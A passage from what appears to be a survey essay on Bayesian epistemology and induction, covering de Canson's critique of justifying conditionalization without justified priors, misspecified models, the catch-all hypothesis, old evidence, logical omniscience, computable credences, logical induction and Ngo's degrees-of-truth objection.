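With λ = 2, this is Ada's rule. With λ = 20, one black raven raises the credence only to 0.52, and as λ grows, the rule approaches Ben's. No positive λ gives Clara's answer. These systems also assign probability zero to a law about infinitely many ravens. Carnap replied that an engineer relying on a law needs only the next few instances to be probable, and Groves likewise thinks an inductive logic can succeed without covering universal laws.

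According to Groves, Carnap meant his systems to state inductive assumptions precisely, not to prove that one set of them is correct, and he regarded the choice between systems as a practical matter. If Groves is right, Carnap conceded more than many objective Bayesians would. They can say that good induction is Bayesian updating from the correct prior, but they must then justify the norm that picks out that prior. In her prior, Ada assumes that ravens tend to match, which is the kind of assumption Hume asked people to justify.

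### De Canson's argument

Howson hoped to avoid this demand by justifying inductive inferences without justifying the beliefs they start from. In her 2025 paper, de Canson first makes the best case she can for this approach. She borrows Peirce's idea that inquiry has to begin with "all the prejudices which we actually have". Isaac Levi concluded from this that people need to justify changes in their beliefs, but not the beliefs they already hold. On this view, Ada and Clara don't need to justify their different starting opinions about ravens. Hume's problem is how they should revise those opinions when they see a raven, and the answer is conditionalization.

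For Howson's solution to work, the rule has to determine what Clara should believe after she sees the black raven. De Canson uses Christopher Meacham's distinction between a narrow and a wide reading of the rule. On the narrow reading, if Clara has her prior and learns that the first raven is black, she ought to adopt a credence of 1/3 that the second is. On the wide reading, she ought to avoid the combination of having that prior, learning that the first raven is black, and not adopting 1/3. She could comply with the wide version by deciding that her prior was silly, so Howson needs the narrow one.

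Lewis's betting argument and Pettigrew and Briggs's accuracy argument support only the wide version, since they don't settle whether to change the prior or the plan. Greaves and Wallace's argument, that a person expects conditionalizing to make her most accurate, supports the narrow version, but it relies on the person's own prior. Among the possibilities in which the first raven is black, Clara thinks a white second raven is twice as likely as a black one. So she expects a squared error of 0.22 from a credence of 1/3 that the second raven is black, and 0.33 from a credence of 2/3. Ada's figures are the other way round. By this argument, each of them should trust her own prior, but if Clara's prior is mere prejudice, so is her estimate of how accurate she will be.

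De Canson thinks this is unavoidable because conditionalization requires people to accept the new evidence and otherwise change their opinions as little as possible, or in Hacking's phrase, to be "true to one's former self". But there is no reason to preserve as much as possible of an opinion that has no justification. To insist that Clara stay close to her prior is to assume that the prior is worth keeping. The narrow rule therefore can't be justified unless the priors are, and Howson's separation fails.

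She says this leaves his followers with two options. The first is to keep conditionalization and admit that they need to say which priors are justified, a question that probabilism and conditionalization don't answer. Samir Okasha and Marc Lange have argued that Bayesians face this question anyway. The second is to keep treating Hume's problem as one about inference alone, and give up the idea that conditionalization is the rule that solves it. Ramsey did this when he judged habits of inference by how often they lead to true beliefs.

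### Whether the argument succeeds

Howson could reply that the same reasoning would undermine deductive logic. Someone who accepts the premises of his argument about flying trout need not accept the conclusion, and would do better to give up a premise, yet the argument is still valid. If conditionalization is logic in this sense, it needs only the wide version. This is a good defence of Howson's claim to have found a logic, but such a logic doesn't require Ada to expect another black raven. She could equally well respond to the first one by switching to Ben's prior. Hume wanted to know what supports the step from the observed to the unobserved, and this defence gives no reason to take it.

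Howson also accepted conditionalization only when a person's credences given the evidence stay the same. If Ada is now certain that the first raven is black, and still has a credence of 2/3 that the second is black given that the first is, then the axioms alone require a credence of 2/3 that the second is black. This holds whether or not her prior was good, so de Canson's argument doesn't affect it. But the axioms don't require Ada to keep that conditional credence when she sees the raven. Howson's own position therefore amounts to de Canson's second option, and her argument refutes the more ambitious view she built from his remarks.

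The step most open to doubt is the claim that staying close to a prior only makes sense if the prior is justified. A walker lost in fog might choose a direction at random and still have a good reason to keep to it, because people who keep changing direction tend to go round in circles. Perhaps people should stick to their priors for a similar reason. But the walker's policy makes sense only because most directions eventually lead to a road. On a small plateau surrounded by cliffs, she would do better to stay where she was. Similarly, anyone who recommends keeping an arbitrary prior has to assume that most priors lead towards the truth, or at least that this one does. That is a claim about which priors are good, of the kind Lin makes when he chooses priors by where they lead, so the analogy ends up supporting de Canson.

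Her argument counts heavily against the subjective form of the induction claim, since conditionalization alone can't make a person's expectations about ravens reasonable. But it doesn't show that conditionalization is the wrong rule for someone whose prior is reasonable.

### Inference without a prior

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, try to avoid the problem by not using a prior. For each possible value of the chance that the sun rises on a given day, they calculate how probable it would be, if that value were true, to get data that fit it at least as badly as the real data do. They call this probability, which is a p-value, the possibility of that value. The possibility of a hypothesis that covers a range of values is the highest possibility of any value in the range, so possibilities do not add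 up as probabilities do. The support for a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility of its denial.

After ten sunrises in ten days, the hypothesis that the chance of sunrise is between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42. Its support is zero, because a chance of 1 lies outside the range and fits the data perfectly. Whatever the true chance is, the method has at most a 5% probability of giving it a possibility of 0.05 or less. Bayesian posteriors don't generally guarantee such a limit on errors.

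On this approach, which doesn't need Jeffreys's half, a chance of exactly 1 remains fully possible as long as the sun keeps rising, and a single failure makes it impossible. But the support for the law stays at zero however long the run, because chances very slightly below 1 are fully possible too. People can therefore keep a law that has survived every test, much as Popper wanted, but the method gives them no positive grounds for believing it.

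Martin and colleagues assume that the person starts with no relevant knowledge, which they admit is usually unrealistic. They also take the statistical model as given. In the sunrise example, the model is that every day is an independent trial with the same chance of success, which already connects tomorrow with the days on record. Without such a connection, the method is as unhelpful as Ben's prior. If the four possibilities for the ravens are separate hypotheses and the first raven is black, BB and BW both remain fully possible, and the method gives no support to either colour for the second raven.

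## False models, unimagined hypotheses and limited reasoners

Ada, Ben and Clara disagreed about priors, but their problem was otherwise easy. Two ravens can be black or white in only four combinations, so one of the four hypotheses had to be true, and anyone can see what each implies. The Bayesian norms describe someone who can list every theory that might be true and see what each implies. Scientists usually can't make such a list, and they may need years to work out what a single theory predicts.

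### When every hypothesis on the list is false

The gambler considers only two hypotheses about her coin, that it is fair and that it lands heads 80% of the time. Suppose the real chance of heads is 0.7. Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens to posteriors in cases like this, and Shalizi and others have since extended his result to data that are not independent. The posterior concentrates on the listed hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. If q(x) is the true probability of an outcome x, and p(x) is its probability according to a hypothesis, the divergence for independent observations is

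d = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

where the sum covers every possible outcome. The divergence is 0 if the hypothesis gets every probability right, and positive otherwise. It measures how far the hypothesis falls behind the truth in log-likelihood, on average, with each observation. After n observations, the posterior of each hypothesis is roughly proportional to its prior multiplied by e^(−nd), so even a small difference in d soon becomes overwhelming.

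With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.082 for the fair coin and 0.028 for the biased one. If the gambler sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, she will be 99.6% confident that the chance of heads is 0.8. More tosses will make her more confident, and she will go on expecting too many heads. If the real chance were about 0.661, both hypotheses would be equally far from the truth. Berk showed that the posterior can then alternate forever between near certainty that the coin is fair and near certainty that it is biased.

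Her calculation used the likelihoods for a chance of exactly 0.8, so its result is not a credence in the weaker hypothesis that 0.8 is the better approximation, though she might say that this is all she meant. The weaker hypothesis is true for every chance above 0.661, including 0.7 and 0.95, so it doesn't make the probability of heads on the next toss 0.8.

According to Gelman and Shalizi, the harm done by a false model ranges from none to severe, depending on what the scientist wants to know. Suppose a biologist weighs 400 birds of a species whose average weight is 10 grams, but misplaces the decimal point in 20 of her records, making those birds appear to weigh about 100 grams. She assumes that the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and estimates its centre. The curve with the smallest divergence from her records is centred on their average, 14.5 grams. Starting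 from a flat prior, she ends up 95% confident that the average weight is between 14.4 and 14.6 grams, although hardly any of the birds weigh that much. If she had recorded every weight correctly, but the weights were spread evenly between 8 and 12 grams, her estimate would have converged on the right average even though the bell curve was still a false model.

Neither the gambler nor the biologist can discover the problem from her posterior. By Doob's theorem, each is certain that she will reach the truth, because she gives zero probability to everything outside her list. In Gelman and Shalizi's words, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". They compare the scientist to an employer and the software that computes her posterior to an employee. The software calculates as if one of the hypotheses were exactly right. The scientist doesn't believe this,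 so she has to check the results by other means.

### The hypothesis nobody has thought of

Adding "none of the above" to the list, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, guarantees that the list includes a true hypothesis. A scientist can give the catch-all whatever prior she likes, but Bayes' theorem also requires a likelihood, and "some other theory is true" doesn't imply any particular probability for the data. The likelihood of the catch-all is an average of the likelihoods of all the theories it covers, weighted by their priors. Nobody has thought of most of those theories, so any figure for it is a guess. The chemist assessing Prout's hypothesis was guessing in this way when he gave the chlorine measurement a probability of 0.01 if the hypothesis was false. No chemist of the time had thought of the true explanation, which was that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes.

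*Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason 2008) shows that a catch-all cannot always be safely left out, even when its prior is small. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.95 in Newtonian physics and 0.05 in the catch-all, and then learns of a new observation. The table gives her posterior for Newtonian physics.

| Likelihood under the catch-all | If Newtonian physics gives the observation a probability of 0.9 | If it gives a probability of 0.01 |
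|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.994 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.16 |

If Newtonian physics makes an observation probable, the observation's unknown likelihood under theories no one has thought of hardly affects a scientist's posterior, but if the observation is very surprising, her posterior could be almost anything. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that scientists can ignore unknown theories only if they are certain that no unknown theory explains the phenomenon, or if at least one known theory makes it reasonably probable. Surprising observations often meet neither condition, and these observations matter most when a theory is in doubt.

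Physicists around 1900 knew that Newtonian physics did not account for Mercury's orbit, the light that hot bodies give off, or the way light knocks electrons out of metal, and Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Gelman and Shalizi point out that some part of the existing physics clearly had to change, although nobody yet had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. They take this as evidence that scientists can test and reject a theory without comparing it with a rival.

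A Bayesian can describe the same episode as a rise in the probability of the catch-all. The physicist in the last row of the table thinks the right theory, whatever it is, would make the observation certain, so her credence in Newtonian physics falls to 0.16. This is a reasonable description of what physicists came to think. But she had to judge for herself that an unknown theory would explain the results much better, and applying Bayes' theorem added little to that judgement.

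De Canson argues that nobody should be completely certain about the unobserved, so anyone who might have missed a possibility needs a catch-all hypothesis, even if they never think of a new theory. She also denies that a credence in a catch-all is uniquely hard to justify, which is hard to dispute given her view that no coherent credence about the unobserved is better justified than any other. But a catch-all still differs from ordinary hypotheses in a way that matters for learning, because its likelihood is a matter of opinion as well as its prior. By contrast, "The coin lands heads 80% of the time" has a definite likelihood for eight heads in ten tosses, which the gambler and her critics can both calculate.

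### Adding a theory to the list

Conditionalization removes possibilities and rescales the rest, so it can't add a theory that someone has only just thought of. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed a rule for adding one, which they call open-minded Bayesianism and which builds on ideas of Abner Shimony and Wesley Salmon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the central idea is to keep the ratios between the credences in the old theories. Suppose a physicist considers theory B twice as probable as theory A, then hears of theory C and thinks it as probable as the other two together. Her credence in C is 1/2, so her credence in A falls from 1/3 to 1/6 and her credence in B from 2/3 to 1/3.

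These credences are conditional on the truth being on her current list, and she doesn't need an opinion about how likely that is. This avoids the problem of the catch-all's likelihood. John Earman objects that people need unconditional credences to make decisions. An engineer deciding whether to build a bridge wants to know how likely it is to stand, and "very likely, if one of my theories is true" doesn't fully answer that. Savage and the economist John Harsanyi thought that people usually have to decide using simplifying assumptions anyway, as the cook with the eggs did. That is true of many decisions, but this reply is less reassuring when the main danger is something the engineer hasn't thought of.

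The rule also doesn't determine how much credence the new theory should get. The gambler who thinks of the alternating pattern only after seeing 20 tosses has to guess what prior she would have given it before the first toss, although she had never considered it, and then update on all 20. If she just gave it a small credence and carried on, she would be ignoring the evidence that suggested it.

Critics think that even the ratios should sometimes change. Suppose a detective thinks the butler and the gardener are equally likely to have committed a burglary, because both had keys. Then she realises for the first time that the burglar could have entered the house through the conservatory. She already knew that only the gardener had access to it. It seems reasonable for her to suspect the gardener more than before, even though she has no new evidence. The ratio rule would forbid this change.

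De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that standard Bayesianism can handle new ideas without a new rule. On her view, a person who thinks of a new theory is dividing a possibility she already had, the catch-all, into smaller ones. If the physicist had credences of 0.3 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.1 in the catch-all, she might now give C a credence of 0.04, leave 0.06 in the catch-all, and keep A and B unchanged. Her credences stay coherent throughout. But Bayesians still need to say how to divide the catch-all, and most of the reasoning that goes into a good new theory happens before that division.

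The standard arguments for conditionalization do not settle these questions. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies them to cases in which someone thinks of a new possibility. The arguments agree about how to respond to new evidence, but he finds that they support different norms here, some too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains people much less when they get a new idea than when they get new evidence. If he is right, these arguments do not cover one of the most important ways scientists change their minds.

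### Evidence that is older than the theory

In 1859, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In November 1915, Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, about 43 arcseconds per century. By then physicists had been certain of the drift for decades, so it already had probability 1 and could not raise the probability of general relativity.

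Clark Glymour used this problem against the Bayesian account of confirmation in 1980, pointing out that scientists argue from old evidence all the time. Copernicus relied on centuries-old observations, and Newton on laws that Kepler had published long before.

Howson replied that the physicist should assess the drift against everything else she knows, but it is hard to say what that includes. She also knows the recorded positions of Mercury, from which astronomers worked out the drift. If she sets aside only the drift, she could recalculate it from the positions. If she sets those aside too, it isn't clear where she should stop. Howson's reply also gives a sense in which the drift supports the theory, but it doesn't explain why Einstein, who had known about the drift all along, became more confident in a particular month.

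That month, Einstein learned that his theory entails the drift. In 1983, Daniel Garber suggested that Einstein could conditionalize on this logical fact. Probabilism in its usual form requires him to be certain of it beforehand, so Garber treated "general relativity entails the drift" as a simple statement, like "the coin is fair", with no internal structure for the axioms to apply to. He required only that someone who is certain of this statement and of the theory also be certain of the drift. He proved that a person can then be coherent while unsure of the statement.

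Garber's proof leaves room for Einstein's credence to rise, but doesn't show that it should. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson gave conditions in 2015 under which it must. They considered whether a theory adequately explains the evidence, and whether its rival does. Suppose a physicist's credence in general relativity would take these values:

| | Newton's theory explains the drift | Newton's theory does not |
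|---|---|---|
| General relativity explains it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| General relativity does not | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both figures in the first row are higher than both figures in the second. If she learns that general relativity explains the drift, her new credence will be an average of the first row, so at least 0.4. If she learns that it doesn't, her new credence will be an average of the second row, so at most 0.3. Her present credence is an average of these two, so learning that general relativity explains the drift must raise it, however probable she thinks each case is. Hartmann and Fitelson need little more than this ordering, which most physicists would have accepted.

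The Stanford Encyclopedia describes van Fraassen's objection that approaches like Garber's are inconsistent under some weak assumptions, because they allow ignorance of logic while keeping axioms that seem to forbid it. Earman used the example of a physics student to raise a different problem. Before she knows anything else about general relativity, a teacher tells her that it entails the old data about Mercury. She is certain of this entailment from the moment she first considers it, and she lowers her credence in Newton's theory. She can't have lowered it by conditionalizing on the entailment, because she was never less than certain of the entailment. The ratio rule does better here, since general relativity is new to her list of hypotheses and takes some credence away from Newton's theory. However, the amount should depend on how well she thinks general relativity explains the Mercury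 data, and the rule doesn't specify it.

### Credences in mathematics

Probabilism in its usual form requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. This requirement rules out some sensible credences. Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, and no foreseeable computer could calculate it, so a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits seems right. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so a logically omniscient reasoner would have a credence of 1 in the right digit and 0 in the others. The credence of 0.1 would also be irrational by the Dutch book argument. Someone who considers $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7 would be sure to lose money either by buying it or by selling it, although no bookmaker could work out which.

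Some Bayesians weaken the requirement. De Finetti and Jeffrey let people have no credence in some statements, provided that the credences they do have could be extended to a complete, coherent set. This allows for someone who has never thought about the digit, but not for someone who has a credence of 0.1 that it is 7. Walley's version lets her give a range instead of a number, as long as the range includes the right answer. She doesn't know the answer, so she can be sure of complying only if she gives the whole range from 0 to 1, which leaves out what she does know. In 1967 Hacking proposed letting people have credences below 1 in any logical truth they have not worked out, which fits the example much better.

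Others keep coherence as an ideal. They distinguish how things would ideally be from what a person should do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses war as an example. There ought to be no war, but a country might be right to fight one if it would end all the others. Similarly, it could be true that credences ought to be coherent even if a person with limited time has no duty to find and remove every inconsistency.

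However, imitating an ideal reasoner can make a person's beliefs worse. Someone might not know which of the ten digits is correct, while an omniscient reasoner would be certain of one. If she copies this certainty by guessing 7, her expected squared error, summed over the ten digits, is 1.8. If she keeps a credence of 0.1 in each, it is 0.9. A defender could reply that she should try to get her credences close to the omniscient ones rather than copy their certainty, and that credences of 0.1 are closer on average. This is correct, but the reply calculates that average by giving each digit a chance of 0.1, which the ideal rules out, and it doesn't explain how she should arrive at those credences.

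Howson has suggested a more practical defence. Statisticians want software to compute a posterior perfectly, and they would gain nothing from software that made human mistakes. This is a good reason to keep the idealization in statistics, where someone has already written down the model, but it does not show that people should reason this way when they are still looking for a model.

### What a computer can calculate

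The philosopher Jennifer Carr defends ideal norms by arguing that norms for limited people are arbitrary. People who adjust their standards to human limits usually excuse a poor memory but not prejudice or wishful thinking, and she thinks only convention separates the two. David Thorstad answers that fixed features of the mind, such as working memory capacity, count as excuses, but a person's particular beliefs do not. The drawback of his view is that the same belief can be rational for one person and irrational for someone with greater abilities.

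Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, seeks a position between them. He assumes only that a reasoner can do no more than a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. If even that machine can't satisfy a norm, he argues, the norm does not apply to people, because nobody can have a duty to do what is impossible for them. The standard is still the same for everyone. He objects that, under ideal norms, a careful planner and a person who lives by horoscopes are equally irrational. This objection is a little unfair, since Julia Staffel and others have developed ways to measure how incoherent someone is.

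Lopez-Wild's main result concerns countable additivity, the extension of the third axiom to infinite lists. Bruno de Finetti rejected it because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. In that lottery, each number has a probability of 0, but the probability that some number wins is 1. Lopez-Wild proves that no computer can calculate probabilities like these. Suppose a program has to estimate the probability that the winning number belongs to a certain set, and it receives information about the set one number at a time. If the numbers from 1 to 1,000 all belong, the set might contain every number, in which case the probability is 1, or it might contain no others, in which case the probability is 0. Both possibilities remain however many numbers the program checks, so it can never guarantee even a rough estimate.

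Lopez-Wild concludes that if real people's credences are coherent, they must be countably additive. This would rule out one reply to Belot, from Elga and others, who suggested giving up countable additivity so that a Bayesian could admit she might never learn the truth. But his result depends on how sets are described to the program that computes the credences. People usually think about infinite sets through short descriptions, such as "every number except 3 and 8". A simple program could take such descriptions as input and assign 0 to any finite set and 1 to any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. Its answers would obey the ordinary axioms but violate countable additivity.

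Lopez-Wild's approach also threatens conditionalization. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved in 2019 that a computer sometimes can't calculate conditional probabilities even when it can calculate the probabilities they come from. By Lopez-Wild's principle, this means conditionalization can't be a norm for everyone in every case, and he asks what rule should replace it. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando are more optimistic about what limited Bayesians can do. They also think computable probabilities are a good model of real reasoners, and they use the theory of algorithmic randomness to describe more exactly which series of observations lead such reasoners to the truth.

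No computer can be logically omniscient about arithmetic. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probabilities for all the statements of arithmetic. If every true statement must have a probability of 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no computer can calculate them. They therefore try a weaker requirement, that every statement provable from the standard axioms of arithmetic has a probability of 1. A computer still can't calculate such probabilities. If it could, another program could go through the statements in order and accept each one or its denial, so that everything accepted so far always had a positive probability of being true together. The program would end up with a consistent set of answers to every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce one.

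For some probabilities that meet the weaker requirement, a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value. But nobody could tell how close the latest estimate was, or whether it was too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless in practice and suggest requiring much less, for example that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B be certain of B. Garber took a similar approach to Einstein's discovery.

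### A market in unproved statements

Another way to avoid requiring omniscience is to weaken the Dutch book argument so that it counts only bets a bookmaker could find by a quick calculation, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes. A credence of 0.1 that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7 is then acceptable, because nobody can work out how to profit from it.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues used this idea in their theory of logical induction (*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017). They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A ticket on a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day serves as the credence in that statement. Every day, a slow but reliable process proves a few more statements. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably quickly and use the prices so far to decide what to buy and sell. The prices count as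 a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the market always charges $0.30 for a ticket on "this digit of π is even", for digits further and further along. About half of the digits calculated so far are even. A trader who buys one ticket for every digit would make about $0.20 per ticket on average as the answers came in, and its profits would grow without limit. Unless some quick method predicts the digits better than chance, the market must therefore raise its prices towards $0.50, even though it has no built-in assumption that the digits behave like random ones.

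Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can generate prices that meet their condition. They also proved that when statements follow a recognisable pattern, their prices approach the right values before the statements are proved, and that in the long run all the prices converge to coherent probabilities. This is consistent with Mercier and colleagues' result, because the prices never reach those probabilities.

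Logical induction keeps the idea that good credences don't expose a person to certain kinds of loss. But it requires coherence only in the limit, and it doesn't use conditionalization to update the market prices that serve as its credences. *Embedded Agency* points out that Bayesian testing requires each hypothesis to specify the probability of every observation. A physicist who hasn't finished her calculations doesn't know what probability general relativity gives to Mercury's drift, so she has no likelihood to use. A trader in logical induction can bet on just the statements it has useful predictions about and ignore the rest.

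The theory's main weakness is that its guarantees concern the long run. The prices on any particular day could be very bad, and the known method for calculating them is far too slow to use. Carnap's complaint about Reichenbach applies here, since a mathematician who wants to know how confident to be in a conjecture this year gets little help. But the theory does show that a reasoner who isn't omniscient can meet a demanding standard of rationality. This weakens the argument that people must treat omniscience as their ideal because no other precise standard exists.

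### Models that are partly true

Richard Ngo, who had argued against strong Bayesianism on LessWrong in 2020, later questioned the assumption that beliefs are about propositions that are either true or false. In one example, which he takes from the writer David Chapman, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told "yes, in the cells of the eggplant". The answer is true, but not in the sense that matters. Approximations raise a similar problem. If a shop is 512 metres away, "the shop is 500 metres away" may be close enough for someone who wants to walk there.

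Ngo thinks people should assess whole models, which can be more or less true. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is a good approximation, but it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which sounds absurd because the Earth has mountains. If we judge these statements separately, we seem to accept the first and reject the second, although it follows from the first. If we judge the spherical model as a whole, we can say that it is excellent for astronomy and useless for choosing a ski resort. Ngo similarly regards general relativity as closer to the truth than Newton's theory, and Newton's theory as closer than Aristotle's. He accepts that general relativity isn't fully true, but thinks it would be absurd to call it false.

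Bayesians on the forum replied that most of this concerns language. A listener who doesn't know what "water" means in a question can ask, and then have a credence in the answer to the more precise question. Approximations can have error margins. "Every point on the Earth's surface is within 15 kilometres of being 6,371 kilometres from its centre" is true, and a person can be as confident of it as of any other truth. Ngo answered that sometimes there is no precise meaning to discover. A friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count. One Bayesian replied that a model can treat the boundary of "extinct" as uncertain, even for someone who knows every physical fact.

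The Bayesians have the stronger argument about refrigerators and shops. Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth, and that Popper's attempt failed. A Bayesian could use a measure such as Kullback-Leibler divergence to rank false hypotheses by how well they fit the data, but the ranking depends on which data are used. For example, the hypothesis that the Earth is a sphere predicts the times of eclipses very well but the heights of mountains badly.

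Error margins are harder to supply for fundamental theories. We can say how far the Earth departs from a sphere because we have measured it. A physicist in 1850 could not have said in what respects Newton's theory was only approximately true, because physicists needed relativity and quantum mechanics to find out. She could have given a margin of error for its predictions about the planets, but that would have left out her beliefs about forces and masses. Ngo's idea of partly true models describes her position more naturally, though she couldn't use it to work out how much to trust the theory in a new case.

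Ngo also complains that Bayesians make evidence sound too easy to get. One "bit" of evidence rules out half of the possibilities, so learning a stranger's sex provides about one bit towards guessing their name. Ngo observes that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed even one bit towards uniting quantum theory with general relativity, the problem would have been solved long ago, since a thousand bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about 10³⁰¹. Physicists have not made such progress because nobody has a list of candidate theories to halve, and most of their work is trying to construct one that is consistent. Several of Ngo's critics accepted this point but rejected degrees of truth. Ngo concludes that Bayesian reasoning is a special case that applies when people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true.
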